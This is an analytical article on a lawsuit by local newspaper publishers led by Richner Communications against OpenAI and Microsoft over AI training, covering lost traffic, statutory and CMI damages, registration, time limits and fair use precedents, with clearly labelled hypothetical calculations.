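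Metzger cites several recent closures with familiar causes. Four Minnesota papers closed because their combined revenue didn't cover their expenses. A Utah paper closed after 136 years when its owners retired, and one in Iowa closed after the county decided not to publish its official notices there. Large enough payments from AI companies might have helped the Minnesota papers, but money alone wouldn't have replaced the retiring owners in Utah.

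A county on Medill's list may still get some coverage. Metzger counted Sullivan County, New Hampshire, as a news desert after the *Eagle Times* closed in 2025, although the *Valley News* still reports on it.

The decline shows that local papers need money, but it doesn't show that the money has to come from AI companies. Metzger counts more than 300 local news startups over five years, and some digital outlets are doing well without any known AI income. But more than 90 percent of digital-only local sites are in metropolitan areas, so they do little for rural counties. Dudley's claim that papers must get paid for online use is most plausible in rural counties, which have few advertisers and donors, but the payments there would probably be small too. Under the hypothetical $42.5 million licensing pool, the *McCook Gazette* would get about $14,400 a year, which might postpone a closure but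 probably wouldn't prevent one.

### How AI answers affect visits to news sites

AI companies can cost a newspaper money through training or through the answers they give. A developer that copies an article for training deprives the newspaper of any fee it could have charged, but the copying doesn't reduce visits to its website. If a chatbot uses the article to answer a question, the newspaper may lose a visit and the income from it. Nearly all the research on traffic is about chatbot answers.

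The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary above its search results, people clicked on an ordinary result in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent when there was no summary. They clicked on a link inside the summary in only 1 percent of visits. This wasn't an experiment, and people may click less anyway on the kinds of searches that produce summaries. Pew also looked at all kinds of searches, not just those for news.

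Publishers' figures also show declines in visits from Google search, but the size varies widely. The Reuters Institute's forecast for 2026 cites data from Chartbeat, which measures traffic for news sites. Those visits fell by about a third worldwide in the year to November 2025, and by 38 percent in the United States. Digital Content Next, a trade group for large publishers, found a median drop of 10 percent among its members in May and June 2025, compared with the same weeks a year earlier. Google changes its search results in many ways, so AI summaries may not explain all of either decline.

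Hangcheng Zhao and Ron Berman, in *The Impact of LLMs on Online News Consumption and Production* (2025), found a moderate, steady decline in traffic to news publishers after August 2024. The decline began nearly two years after ChatGPT's release but only a few months after Google began showing AI summaries to all its US users. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI in search has contributed more to the decline than chatbots have.

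Google is not a defendant in the Richner suit, and OpenAI and Microsoft would not have to pay for any readers that Google's summaries have taken from local papers. Their own effect on readership is harder to measure, because someone who asks ChatGPT about a school budget instead of searching for it does not show up in the newspaper's records. ChatGPT does send some readers to news sites. Similarweb, another traffic measurement company, counted about 25 million such visits in the first five months of 2025, up from under 1 million a year earlier. But monthly visits to news sites from search had fallen by about 600 million since their peak in mid-2024, so ChatGPT was replacing less than 1 percent of the loss.

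In the complaint, Richner Communications and the other publishers allege that the defendants' products answer questions with material from newspaper websites, without necessarily linking to or naming the sites. The publishers don't estimate how many readers they have lost as a result.

Word-for-word copying is probably not the main reason for any lost visits. OpenAI counted 24 verbatim reproductions in 20 million chat logs in the consolidated litigation, according to PPC Land (2026). OpenAI is a defendant, but even if the true number were a hundred times higher, it would be about one chat in 8,000. Most readers who stay away presumably got what they needed from a summary. Copyright doesn't cover the facts in a summary, which makes the lost traffic harder to recover through a copyright claim.

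Evidence specific to local papers is thin. Metzger reports that monthly page views at 100 of the largest papers fell by more than 40 percent on average in four years. The largest papers aren't typical of local ones, and that period began before ChatGPT existed, when the pandemic was still drawing people to the news. The trend seems to have continued. Editor and Publisher's *Local news losses accelerate as digital traffic plunges, Medill warns* (2026) describes digital audiences as "shrinking dramatically".

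A rough calculation shows what this could mean for one small paper. The *Valley News* gets 600,000 page views a month. Suppose that half of them come from Google searches and that the paper loses 38 percent of those, the US figure in Chartbeat's data:

- 300,000 × 0.38 = 114,000 page views lost each month
- 114,000 page views at $10 of advertising per thousand = $1,140 a month, or about $13,700 a year

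The share from Google and the advertising rate are guesses. Lost subscriptions could easily cost more, since 100 subscribers paying $15 a month bring in $18,000 a year. Losses of this size wouldn't close the *Valley News*, but the money could pay for part of a reporter's job, and the paper already relies on donors to fund two reporting jobs. The paper told advertisers in December 2025 that its digital audience was growing, so it may not have lost any visits overall.

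### The "death knell" and Microsoft's reply

The Richner publishers make a much stronger prediction than Dudley does. They write that the AI boom "will be a death knell for local journalism" unless the courts hold the defendants accountable. They don't forecast closures or give figures for lost revenue. The available evidence suggests that AI is worsening an existing decline, perhaps considerably, but it doesn't show that AI will destroy the industry.

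The prediction also assumes that holding OpenAI and Microsoft accountable would change the outcome. Even if the publishers won on every point, print advertising wouldn't come back, Google could keep summarizing the news until someone sued it successfully, and any chatbot could still restate the facts in a local story.

Microsoft told Dudley that AI tools cannot replace "the vital role that journalists and local news organizations play". This is true of reporting, since Copilot can't attend a selectboard meeting, notice who looks uncomfortable and ask about it afterwards. But Microsoft's statement doesn't address the publishers' complaint that, once a reporter has done that work, Copilot can replace a visit to the newspaper's website.

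The two positions are compatible. If AI tools can't replace local reporters, the companies that sell those tools depend on someone continuing to pay the reporters. Microsoft has a reason to want local papers to survive, and it has funded some journalism projects. But each AI company would be better off if its competitors paid, since a surviving paper's articles would be available to all of them. That is a reasonable policy argument for requiring payment, but a judge deciding a copyright case may give it little weight.

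### Whether a win would help other papers

Dudley's figure of roughly 5,400 papers matches Medill's 2025 count of all US newspapers, so it includes hundreds owned by large chains, some of which already have their own licensing deals or lawsuits. The independent papers he is most concerned about are a smaller group.

A win could help them indirectly. If an appeals court held that training on news without permission was unlawful, every publisher with registered articles would have a stronger position in negotiations. A settlement would do less, because it binds only the parties and its terms are often secret. Dudley's view that the courts are the best remaining route is reasonable if the aim is to make AI companies pay, since the bills that came closest to making online platforms pay failed. But California's tax credit, which became law after his column appeared, may do more to keep reporters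 employed, and sooner.

Spence Purnell argues almost the opposite of Dudley's case in *Local News Could Lose in The New York Times vs. OpenAI Case* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. Purnell points out that *The New York Times*, with nearly 13 million subscribers, competes with local papers for the one news subscription most people will ever buy. He cites the Justice Department's warning that license fees would go disproportionately to large, established outlets because they have published so much. Local newsrooms use AI to search public records and cover meetings cheaply. Purnell argues that these tools would become more expensive and less capable if developers had to pay for training material.

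He is probably right about who would get most of the money. In the hypothetical pool, an imaginary national daily would receive $2.1 million by word count, about 150 times as much as the *Gazette*. But a small payment is better for the *Gazette* than none, unless the cost of its AI tools rises by more. OpenAI charges businesses $20 a month per user, according to the complaint. If license fees doubled that price and the *Gazette* bought a subscription for each of its 23 employees, it would pay an extra $5,520 a year, which is less than its payment from the pool. Many other papers could receive no license fees and still have to pay the higher price.

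Purnell also warns that an order to destroy models trained on copyrighted articles could take away systems that local newsrooms rely on. He is writing about the *Times* case, but the Richner publishers ask for a similar order over their registered works. Such an order could disrupt newsrooms, but a judge could instead award money, and newsrooms could switch to another company's model, so the lasting harm to them would probably be limited.

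### The local news groups' brief

On 30 October 2026, a coalition of local news groups filed an amicus brief, which lets outsiders give a court their views on a case. The signatories included Rebuild Local News, the journalists' union NewsGuild-CWA, Local Independent Online News Publishers and the National Association of Hispanic Publications, according to Rebuild Local News' *Local News Publishers, Unions and Advocacy Groups File Amicus Brief* (2026). The Institute for Rural Journalism and Community Issues also signed. The groups mainly argue that AI companies threaten community journalism by using news without paying for it.

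The brief almost certainly belongs to the consolidated OpenAI litigation, not the Richner suit. Albanese (2026) reports in *Copyright Infringement Lawsuit Against OpenAI Draws More than 50 (Very Illuminating) Amicus* that outside briefs in the consolidated litigation were due the same day, and that the court had received 52 by then. Half supported the plaintiffs, 18 the defendants, and eight were neutral. Judge Sidney Stein accepted 56 briefs on 6 November, according to Hendrix (2026) in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight*.

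The local groups' brief is perhaps most useful for its range of signatories. Newspaper owners have an obvious interest in license fees, but a union represents the people who write the articles, who aren't guaranteed a share. Some of the online publishers have never printed a newspaper. Rebuild Local News's coalition has 55 member organizations representing 3,000 newsrooms and 15,000 journalists, according to *Written Testimony of Steven Waldman, President of Rebuild Local News* (Waldman, 2026), but not all of its members signed the brief.

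The groups' claim has the same problem as Dudley's. Medill's figures can show that local news is fragile, and the traffic studies can show that AI answers reduce visits, but neither shows how much of the damage comes from OpenAI's or Microsoft's copying.

America's Newspapers, a trade association, also filed a brief, asking the court to consider what the case means for local papers and their communities, according to Editor and Publisher's *America’s Newspapers files amicus brief in OpenAI and Microsoft copyright litigation* (2026). The News/Media Alliance filed another jointly with the National Newspaper Association, the National Press Photographers Association and the investigative newsroom ProPublica. Editor and Publisher's *News/Media Alliance files amicus brief in news publisher suits* describes that case as covering both training and real-time AI answers. The ruling on answers may matter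 more to local papers, because they could be losing readers to those answers.

The American Library Association and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, also care about public access to information, but they supported OpenAI and Microsoft, as Hendrix notes.

Stein has better evidence about lost visits than any of these outside groups. The parties' filings include traffic figures, which are blacked out in the public versions, according to PPC Land.

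## Why the papers sued together, and what they could win

Evidence like those traffic figures is expensive to collect and fight over. By July 2026 *The New York Times* had spent more than $28 million on its case against OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Dudley. 久遠 (2026) reports in *ニューヨーク・タイムズ、デジタル購読者42万人純増で総購読者1376万人に 営業利益16.4%増* that the company spent another $3.8 million on AI litigation in the third quarter. That brings the total to about $32 million, not counting the second quarter. Some of this money may have gone to suits against other AI companies, because The New York Times Company (2026) reports one figure for all its "Generative AI Litigation Costs".

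The bills vary but show no sign of ending. The *Times* spent $4.6 million in the third quarter of 2024, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Adds 260,000 Digital Subs, Boosts Profits by 19.6%*, and $2.4 million in the same quarter of 2025, according to TheWrap's *The New York Times Tops 12 Million Subscribers for First Time*. It can afford this, with an operating profit of $121.9 million in the third quarter of 2026.

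The Richner publishers could not afford $28 million. Split equally among their 24 or so owners, it would come to nearly $1.2 million each, and one of those owners, Rye Media Partners, has three employees. In their complaint, the publishers cite OpenAI revenue of $2 billion a month, which is about $28 million every ten hours.

### What the newspapers can share

The older plaintiffs have presumably spent much of their money on getting evidence from OpenAI and analyzing it. In January 2026, a judge ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million anonymized chat logs (Berg, *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*, 2026). In March, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce 88 million logs from before it began filtering out copied books and articles, and parts of its president's journal (Bloomberg Law, *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit*, 2026). Experts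 for the *Times*, the *Daily News* and Ziff Davis ran more than 250 million prompts to test what the models had memorized, according to OpenAI's *Defendants’ Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026).

Suing together spreads the cost of work that every plaintiff needs. One law firm wrote one complaint for all 35 publishers, and one consultant searched two datasets for all their websites. The lawyers could also build on complaints that judges had already examined. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein dismisses some but not all claims v. OpenAI and Microsoft* (2025) quotes the Center for Investigative Reporting's claim about the removal of copyright management information (CMI). That claim survived a motion to dismiss, and the Richner publishers make nearly the same claim.

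The evidence is harder to reuse because courts usually restrict confidential documents to the case that produced them. The Richner publishers can't just ask the *Times* for its files, but Judge Sidney Stein could give them access to the existing record if he takes their case. They would especially want evidence of what OpenAI knew when it removed bylines and copyright notices, which JD Supra describes as critical in The Intercept's similar case.

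They would still need to find their own articles in OpenAI's data. The earlier plaintiffs may have made that easier. In July 2026 several of them, filing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting its ability to search its training datasets. *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (O'Brien and Noveck, 2026) reports that a lawyer for the *Daily News* said the misrepresentations had gone on for two years. If OpenAI can search the data easily, looking for the *McCook Gazette*'s web address should take little time or money.

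Suing late also let the Richner publishers include accusations from the start that earlier plaintiffs could not add. *US judge spares Microsoft expanded AI infringement claims by newspapers* (Whitford, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Stein refused to let the *Times* and a group of regional papers accuse Microsoft of deeper involvement in training, because they had asked too late in the case. The Richner publishers allege that Microsoft was "intimately involved in every step" of training, though they rely on direct and vicarious infringement, not the contributory infringement theory that the earlier plaintiffs wanted to expand.

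But earlier plaintiffs' mistakes can also hurt a late plaintiff. In October 2026 the news plaintiffs withdrew a study after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had paid for it without disclosing this. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit* calls it one of the plaintiffs' key studies. The Richner publishers will presumably need different evidence for whatever point it supported.

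A joint lawsuit also lets small papers bargain together with less antitrust risk, because competitors can share a lawyer and settle claims over past copying. A settlement that set prices for future articles might still carry that risk.

Sharing a lawyer also creates a conflict, because Platkin LLP represents both the five publishers with infringement claims and the thirty without them, and the five could ask for a larger share of any settlement. Under New York's professional conduct rules, a lawyer can't settle for several clients as a group unless each agrees in writing after learning the terms. One publisher could therefore refuse its part of a deal, even though OpenAI would probably want to settle with everyone at once.

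Neither the firm nor its clients seem to have published their fee agreement. The publishers ask the court to make the defendants pay their legal fees, but that would help only if they won. The smallest papers could hardly pay lawyers by the hour for years, so the firm will probably take a percentage of whatever they recover.

### What registration is worth

A publisher that proves infringement can ask for its actual damages (the money it lost), plus any of the infringer's profits that came from the copying. Both are hard for a local paper to prove. OpenAI's expert, the economist Avi Goldfarb, used data on individual people to test whether adopting ChatGPT changed how often they visited the older plaintiffs' sites, and found no effect. The plaintiffs' experts criticize his analysis, but OpenAI argues that they haven't measured any loss themselves. Goldfarb didn't have enough data to repeat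 the analysis for The Intercept or the Center for Investigative Reporting, and most of the Richner papers would probably have too little data as well.

A claim on OpenAI's profits is no easier, because nobody has a good way to measure how much of OpenAI's revenue, if any, depends on one small paper's articles.

Statutory damages avoid these problems because the owner doesn't have to prove a loss. Section 504 of the Copyright Act allows $750 to $30,000 for each infringed work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was willful. A jury can choose any amount in the range. The owner gets only one award per work from the same infringer, so copying one article to train GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 would not triple the award.

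The date of registration is crucial. An owner can sue over old copying after registering late, but under section 412 it generally gets statutory damages and legal fees only in these cases:

- It registered the work before the infringement began.
- It registered the work within three months of first publishing it.

Suppose a paper published a story in 2018, OpenAI copied it in 2019, and the paper registered it in 2025. The paper could sue, but only for its actual damages and OpenAI's profits from the copying. That limit might still apply if OpenAI trained on the story again after registration, because New York's federal courts generally treat continued copying by the same infringer as part of the original infringement.

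Richner Communications and the other publishers write that "certain Publishers" pay to register their work. The five with infringement claims list their registered works in exhibits, but the body of the complaint includes no registration dates. Those dates could matter more than the number of articles. The five also say that their websites carry substantially the same articles as their print editions, probably because OpenAI allegedly copied web pages and newspapers usually register their printed issues.

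Registration has been fairly cheap for printed papers. The Copyright Office lets a newspaper register a month of issues in one application, which covers the articles the paper fully owns. At the 2024 fee of $95, a year of issues would cost $1,140, though someone still has to prepare the applications. That is a small expense for the *Arkansas Democrat-Gazette*, but a weekly could easily skip it, especially if it never expected to sue.

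Online-only articles used to be much more expensive to register. A news site generally had to register staff articles one at a time, for $65 each, which comes to $135,200 a year for a site that publishes 40 a week. In July 2024 the Copyright Office began accepting a month of updates to a news website in one application, for $95. This made registration much cheaper for articles published since then, but registering older articles this way doesn't make a paper eligible for statutory damages if OpenAI had copied them years earlier.

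The thirty publishers could still register old articles and add infringement claims. They would have to prove their losses, so these claims might be worth little more than a license fee. The claims could still be useful because they would give the publishers a claim against Microsoft as well as OpenAI.

### Counting articles or issues

Consider a weekly that prints 40 articles an issue, owns all of them and registered every issue on time. It publishes 2,080 articles a year. If OpenAI infringed all of them, the result depends mainly on what a court counts as one "work":

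| What the court counts | Number | Minimum | Ordinary maximum | Maximum if willful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each article | 2,080 | $1,560,000 | $62,400,000 | $312,000,000 |
| Each issue | 52 | $39,000 | $1,560,000 | $7,800,000 |

The minimum damages if each article is counted equal the ordinary maximum if each issue is counted. For most small papers, $1.56 million would be a very large sum, while $39,000 wouldn't pay a reporter for a year.

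The argument for counting issues comes from the statute, which provides that "all the parts of a compilation or derivative work constitute one work". A newspaper issue is a compilation of articles. The Second Circuit, the appeals court for New York, applied this language to music in *Bryant v. Media Right Productions* (2010). The owners had released songs on albums, so the court allowed one award per album, even though the infringer had sold the songs individually.

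The same court distinguished that case in *EMI Christian Music Group v. MP3tunes* (2016), allowing an award for each song because the owners had sold songs individually as well as on albums. In New York, the number of awards therefore depends on how the owner issued the work, not how the infringer used it. Some other appeals courts ask instead whether each part has economic value of its own.

Neither New York case was about newspapers, but a news article on its own web page looks more like a song sold separately, because a reader can open, share or link to it without seeing the rest of the issue. OpenAI could answer that the paper registered the issue and sells subscriptions to the whole paper, not to single stories. The publishers seem to have the better argument for articles they posted separately. Their argument would be weaker for a paper that posted only scanned copies of its issues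 online.

Registering a month of issues in one application shouldn't reduce the count any further. Under the Copyright Office's rules, a group registration doesn't make the group one compilation, so a month of weekly issues still counts as four or five works.

The older plaintiffs are asking for damages per article, according to Rijo. They assert rights in 10.8 million works, so the minimum of $750 per work would come to $8.1 billion if they won on all of them. A sum that large gives OpenAI strong reasons to settle if it loses on fair use and to dispute how the works are counted.

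Counting issues would hurt the *Valley News* less than it would a weekly. The paper printed seven days a week until the end of 2023, so a year of registered issues would carry minimum damages of about $274,000. Under this method, a daily gets about seven times as much as a weekly, even if the weekly publishes as many articles.

### Why unregistered papers rely on the CMI claim

Owners can seek statutory damages for CMI removal without registering anything, because section 412 doesn't apply. These damages range from $2,500 to $25,000 per violation. If removing the CMI from each article counts as one violation, a year of the same weekly's articles would bring between $5.2 million and $52 million. Even the low end of that range is more than three times what the paper would get for the copying itself, which is strange for an owner that never registered.

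The plaintiffs' text in the public dataset C4 amounts to roughly 240,000 articles. The same calculation, at $2,500 per article, would give the coalition about $600 million. This figure only illustrates the stakes, because C4 isn't OpenAI's dataset and the publishers would have to prove every violation.

OpenAI would probably argue that there were far fewer violations. In *McClatchey v. Associated Press* (2007), a federal judge in Pennsylvania held that the news agency committed one violation when it sent one photograph to many subscribers, not one for each recipient. OpenAI could argue that running an extraction program over a dataset was also a single act. If a court accepted that, a publisher might get only $2,500 to $25,000 per dataset. The publishers could reply that *McClatchey* concerned a single work with many recipients, whereas OpenAI removed information from many different works.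 That seems a good answer, though a judge might be reluctant to award hundreds of millions of dollars for missing bylines.

Stein has rejected two other kinds of claim that don't require registration. In 2025 he dismissed newspapers' claims of unfair competition by misappropriation, according to IPWatchdog's *New York Judge Keeps Key Aspects of Suit Against OpenAI Alive* (2025), and ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein issues opinion rejecting most of OpenAI’s motion to dismiss* (2025) notes that the dismissal was permanent. Such claims might have been valuable to local papers because they can sometimes protect the effort of gathering facts. In December 2025 he rejected Ziff Davis's unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI, ruling that federal copyright law displaces it, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Stein rejects Ziff Davis DMCA claim* (2025).

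This leaves CMI removal as the main way for a paper without registrations to seek money over training. That option may not last, because OpenAI has asked Stein to reject the older plaintiffs' CMI claims without a trial, along with their infringement claims. If he finds that OpenAI had no reason to know that removing bylines would help infringement, the thirty Richner publishers will find it very hard to show otherwise about the same software. If he lets the claims go to trial, the Richner publishers will be in a much better bargaining position.

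### The three-year time limit

A copyright owner has three years to sue after its claim accrues, and the same limit applies to CMI claims. Under the "discovery rule", New York's federal courts count the three years from when the owner discovers the infringement, or when a reasonably careful owner would have discovered it. In *Warner Chappell Music v. Nealy* (2024), the US Supreme Court assumed, without deciding, that this rule is correct, and held that an owner with a timely claim can recover damages even for infringement more than three years before the suit.

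The Richner publishers filed on 24 June 2026. OpenAI built WebText by 2019 and released GPT-3 in 2020, both well outside the three-year limit, so claims over the early models depend on the discovery rule. Even under that rule, the claims could be too late if the publishers should have discovered the copying before 24 June 2023.

OpenAI tried a similar argument against the *Times* and the *Daily News*, which sued in December 2023 and April 2024. It asked Stein to dismiss their claims over copying done more than three years before they filed. He refused in 2025, finding that OpenAI had not yet shown that the newspapers knew or should have known about the copying. This wasn't a final decision on the facts, so OpenAI could raise the issue again with better evidence.

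The ruling helps the Richner publishers, but they waited much longer to sue. They argue that OpenAI's secrecy made the copying effectively impossible to detect, and that they discovered it only "years later", though they don't say exactly when. It is quite plausible that a paper with three employees and no technical staff never looked for its articles in a training dataset.

OpenAI will probably point to what was public by early 2023. ChatGPT was already famous. In April 2023 *The Washington Post* published an online tool that let anyone check how much of a website's text was in C4, one of the two datasets that the publishers' consultant later searched. A publisher could have found some of the same evidence in a few minutes, more than three years before suing. The publishers could reasonably reply that Google made C4 and that a search of it wouldn't have revealed what OpenAI had done.

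Their argument that the infringement was willful slightly complicates this. The publishers write that examples of infringement were "widely publicized" after ChatGPT and the Microsoft products came out, to show that the defendants knew about it. That publicity also makes it easier to argue that the newspapers should have noticed. But the lawsuits they cite as examples date from 2023, and may all be recent enough not to count against the publishers.

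The filing date suggests that the lawyers had the deadline in mind. The writers Paul Tremblay and Mona Awad brought one of the first suits over ChatGPT's training, against OpenAI, on 28 June 2023. The Richner publishers filed four days before that suit's third anniversary. This could be a coincidence, since so many people sued in the second half of 2023 that almost any date in late 2026 is close to some anniversary. Still, a publisher that waited until 2027 would have had to explain why three years of news about the *Times*'s lawsuit hadn't alerted it. The deadline explains the decision to sue in 2026 at least as well as any sudden fall in revenue.

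The time limit for suing runs separately for each new act of copying, so claims over recent articles and models should be in time. But when Ziff Davis tried to sue over newer models, Stein (2025), in *Opinion & Order*, put those claims on hold, including the ones over o1, GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The same could happen to the Richner publishers. Their claims over older models, which are the most exposed to the time limit, would then go first.

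### The Anthropic settlement as a yardstick

The AI company Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by book authors. The settlement covers about 482,000 books at roughly $3,000 each, before legal fees. That is four times the statutory minimum of $750, but a fiftieth of the $150,000 maximum for willful infringement.

Anthropic paid because of how it had obtained the books. Judge William Alsup had ruled that training on books was fair use, but that downloading pirated copies and keeping them in a permanent library was not. After he allowed the authors to sue as a class, Anthropic faced a trial over hundreds of thousands of works. At up to $150,000 per work, damages could in theory have exceeded $70 billion, so settling for $1.5 billion was fairly attractive.

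By contrast, the Richner publishers allege that OpenAI took articles from their own websites and public archives, not from a pirate library. Readers could open many of those pages for free. If Stein agrees with Alsup about training, the publishers would need a reason other than piracy to call the original copying unlawful.

Evidence in the *Times* case that OpenAI got around paywalls could lead to more lawsuits and strengthen publishers in licensing talks, according to Davies and Guaglione (2026), in *Paywall violation ‘eviscerates’ fair use defense*. The Richner publishers make the same kind of accusation but haven't given an example from their own sites.

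The authors' settlement with Anthropic also shows how much registration matters. Anthropic had downloaded about seven million pirated copies of books. Many were duplicates, and the settlement also excluded books whose owners hadn't registered them in time. A similar rule for newspapers would exclude most of the Richner plaintiffs entirely.

The price per book is a poor guide to the value of a news article. By the estimate from C4, Newspapers of New Hampshire, which publishes the *Valley News*, has about 4,400 articles in that dataset. Suppose that all of them qualified:

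- At $3,000 per article, the company would get $13.2 million.
- If an average book has 80,000 words, $3,000 is 3.75 cents a word. A 400-word article would get $15, and the company would get $66,000.

The second figure is probably too low, because a short article can be as valuable to its owner as several pages of a book, and the statutory minimum is the same for both. But OpenAI would certainly resist paying as much for a 400-word report on a planning meeting as for a book. Any amount between the two figures is open to negotiation, and the publishers' bargaining power depends on rulings that courts haven't made yet.

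### Losing, waiting and dividing the money

If the publishers lose, they get nothing for the copying and may have to pay the defendants' legal fees, because a judge in a copyright case can order the losing side to pay the winner's. A judge is less likely to do this when the losing argument was reasonable, and would probably find the publishers' argument reasonable because judges have disagreed about AI training. Publishers that registered their copyrights late are worse off, since they can't recover their own fees if they win on infringement but may still have to pay the defendants' fees if they lose. The fee agreement might protect small papers from some of these costs.

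A lawsuit also takes up a newsroom's time. OpenAI can demand records of a paper's readership, finances and use of AI tools. It obtained such records from the *Times* and now cites the newspaper's use of OpenAI's models in its fair use argument. A daily with a staff of 24 would have to find the same kinds of records while putting out a paper.

The wait could be long. The *Times* sued in December 2023, and the parties asked for summary judgment in September 2026, with a possible trial still ahead, as Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026) reports. If the Richner case also took 32 months to reach this stage, it would get there in early 2029, with a possible trial and appeal to follow. It could move faster if evidence from the older cases can be used, or more slowly if it is paused until Stein or the Second Circuit rules.

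Raw Story's case is a warning to papers that have only a CMI claim. Almost three years after suing, the news site has won its appeal, but it has only gained permission to write a new complaint.

Even a good settlement could look modest by the time it reached a small paper. Suppose that the Richner publishers settled for $90 million, which is 15 percent of the $600 million minimum calculated above for CMI removal. Suppose also that their lawyers took a third, a common share in cases where clients pay only if they win. The remaining $60 million, divided by the amount of each company's text in C4, would come to:

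| Publisher | Share of the text | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Ogden Newspapers | 55% | $33.0 million |
| CherryRoad Media | 12.3% | $7.4 million |
| Newspapers of New Hampshire | 1.8% | $1.1 million |
| Rust Publishing NE (*McCook Gazette*) | 0.5% | $314,000 |
| Rye Media Partners | 0.09% | $55,000 |

The settlement is invented, and the publishers could divide the money differently, such as by paying more for registered works. Under this method, though, more than half would go to the largest company in the suit. The *Gazette* would receive a helpful sum, equal to nearly 22 years of income from the hypothetical licensing pool. With its share, *The Rye Record* might be able to hire someone for a year.

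Staff reporters have no automatic right to any money the papers win, and freelancers' rights depend on their contracts. *Two more newsrooms are suing OpenAI. It's complicated* points out that in the Anthropic settlement, many publishers kept money instead of passing it on to authors, even where the rights had returned to them. A newspaper owner could spend its award on journalism, as the Richner publishers' public arguments imply, but it could also repay debts or take the money as profit, and the publishers' complaint doesn't commit them to hiring reporters.

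## Whether fair use protects AI training on local news

These sums will matter little if OpenAI was entitled to copy the articles for free. Fair use would defeat the five publishers' infringement claims over training, and probably also the claim about missing bylines that the other thirty depend on. No court seems to have decided whether training a chatbot on newspapers is fair use, so an invented news story can help show how the arguments apply.

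Suppose the select board of a small New Hampshire town votes 3 to 2 to sell the old firehouse to a developer for $310,000. Only one reporter attends. The next day's paper runs a 400-word story that includes this sentence: "Chairman Dale Pruitt cast the deciding vote without looking at the three retired firefighters in the front row." OpenAI copies the story from the paper's website and trains a model on it.

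### What the paper owns in the story

The vote, the price and the buyer's name are facts, and anyone may repeat them. It is also a fact that the chairman avoided the firefighters' eyes, even though a less attentive reporter would have missed it. The paper's copyright covers the sentence describing that moment, the rest of the story's wording and, to a limited extent, the selection and order of the details. It doesn't cover what residents said at the meeting, because the paper's reporter didn't write those words.

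A chatbot could use the story in several ways, with different legal results:

- It could state that the board voted 3 to 2 to sell the firehouse for $310,000. This takes only facts and infringes nothing.
- It could retell the whole story in the same order, with the same details and slightly different words. This might infringe.
- It could repeat the story word for word. This would infringe unless fair use or a license covered it.

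In *Nihon Keizai Shimbun v. Comline* (1999), the Second Circuit considered whether Comline could sell English abstracts of Japanese business news. The court agreed that Comline could report the same facts, but found that most of the abstracts infringed copyright because they followed the original articles so closely. It also rejected Comline's fair use defense.

Judge Sidney Stein, who is overseeing the consolidated OpenAI litigation, has applied the distinction to ChatGPT. In April 2025 he rejected a claim over summaries of news articles, writing that works aren't legally similar when they share only "general or underlying facts and ideas". But in October 2025 he refused to dismiss authors' claims based on ChatGPT's outputs, as Smith reports in *OpenAI Gets Denied Dismissal in Copyright Infringement Claim*. A detailed summary of a novel can take protected material because the novelist invented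 the plot and characters, whereas a summary of the firehouse story would take mostly facts.

Being the only source of a fact gives a newspaper very little extra protection under copyright law. A paper whose reporter was the only one at a vote still doesn't own the result. In 1918 the US Supreme Court gave the Associated Press some protection against a rival that copied its fresh news, but under a separate doctrine called misappropriation. Federal courts in New York have since narrowed that doctrine considerably. Stein has dismissed the older plaintiffs' misappropriation claims, and the Richner publishers haven't made any.

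The paper may not be the only source for long, because New Hampshire towns must make the minutes of public meetings available within five business days. The minutes would include the vote and the price, but not the firefighters.

Having the story exclusively could help the paper prove that OpenAI copied it. If a model without web access can describe the firefighters in the front row, that detail almost certainly came from the paper or from someone who had copied it. But OpenAI could reply that the model kept only a fact.

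### Three cases about AI training

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the case behind Anthropic's settlement with book authors, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco ruled in June 2025 that training on books was fair use. He called it "spectacularly" transformative. The authors worried that Anthropic's models would produce a flood of competing books. Alsup compared this to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same.

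Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. He also ruled for the developer, but mainly because the 13 authors had offered almost no evidence of harm to their market. He thought developers would "generally need to pay copyright holders" for training material, because a model could flood the market with competing works. That part of his opinion is dicta, meaning remarks that weren't needed to decide the case and aren't binding.

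The two judges agreed about the purpose of training but disagreed about harm. The next month, Edward Lee, a law professor, told the US Senate's judiciary committee that they were right about the purpose (Lee, 2025).

The most recent ruling is the Third Circuit's decision of 29 September 2026 against ROSS Intelligence, a startup that had built a search engine for legal research. ROSS hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos. Each had a legal question and several passages from court opinions, labeled by how well they answered it. The contractor based many of the questions on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters adds to opinions on its Westlaw service. ROSS's customers saw only passages from court opinions, which nobody owns, and never saw the headnotes.

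ROSS still lost: the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, found that it had infringed 2,243 headnotes, and three appeals judges agreed that this was not fair use. Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc* that the dispute was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS had used the headnotes for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's and had hoped to compete with it directly. It advertised against Westlaw, and some law firms switched.

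Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence helps the newspapers because the court rejected ROSS's fair use defense even though the headnotes it copied were short and factual, like much local news. ROSS's customers never saw the copies either, so under this ruling copying is not automatically fair use just because it is hidden from users.

But Montgomery-Reeves also noted that ROSS's product was "not a generative AI", because it returned existing text and created no new expression. OpenAI can argue that ChatGPT does create new expression. Jahner (2026), in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, had listed this difference before the argument, along with the low creativity of the headnotes and the directness of the competition. The creativity point should help the newspapers, since their articles have at least as much original writing as a headnote.

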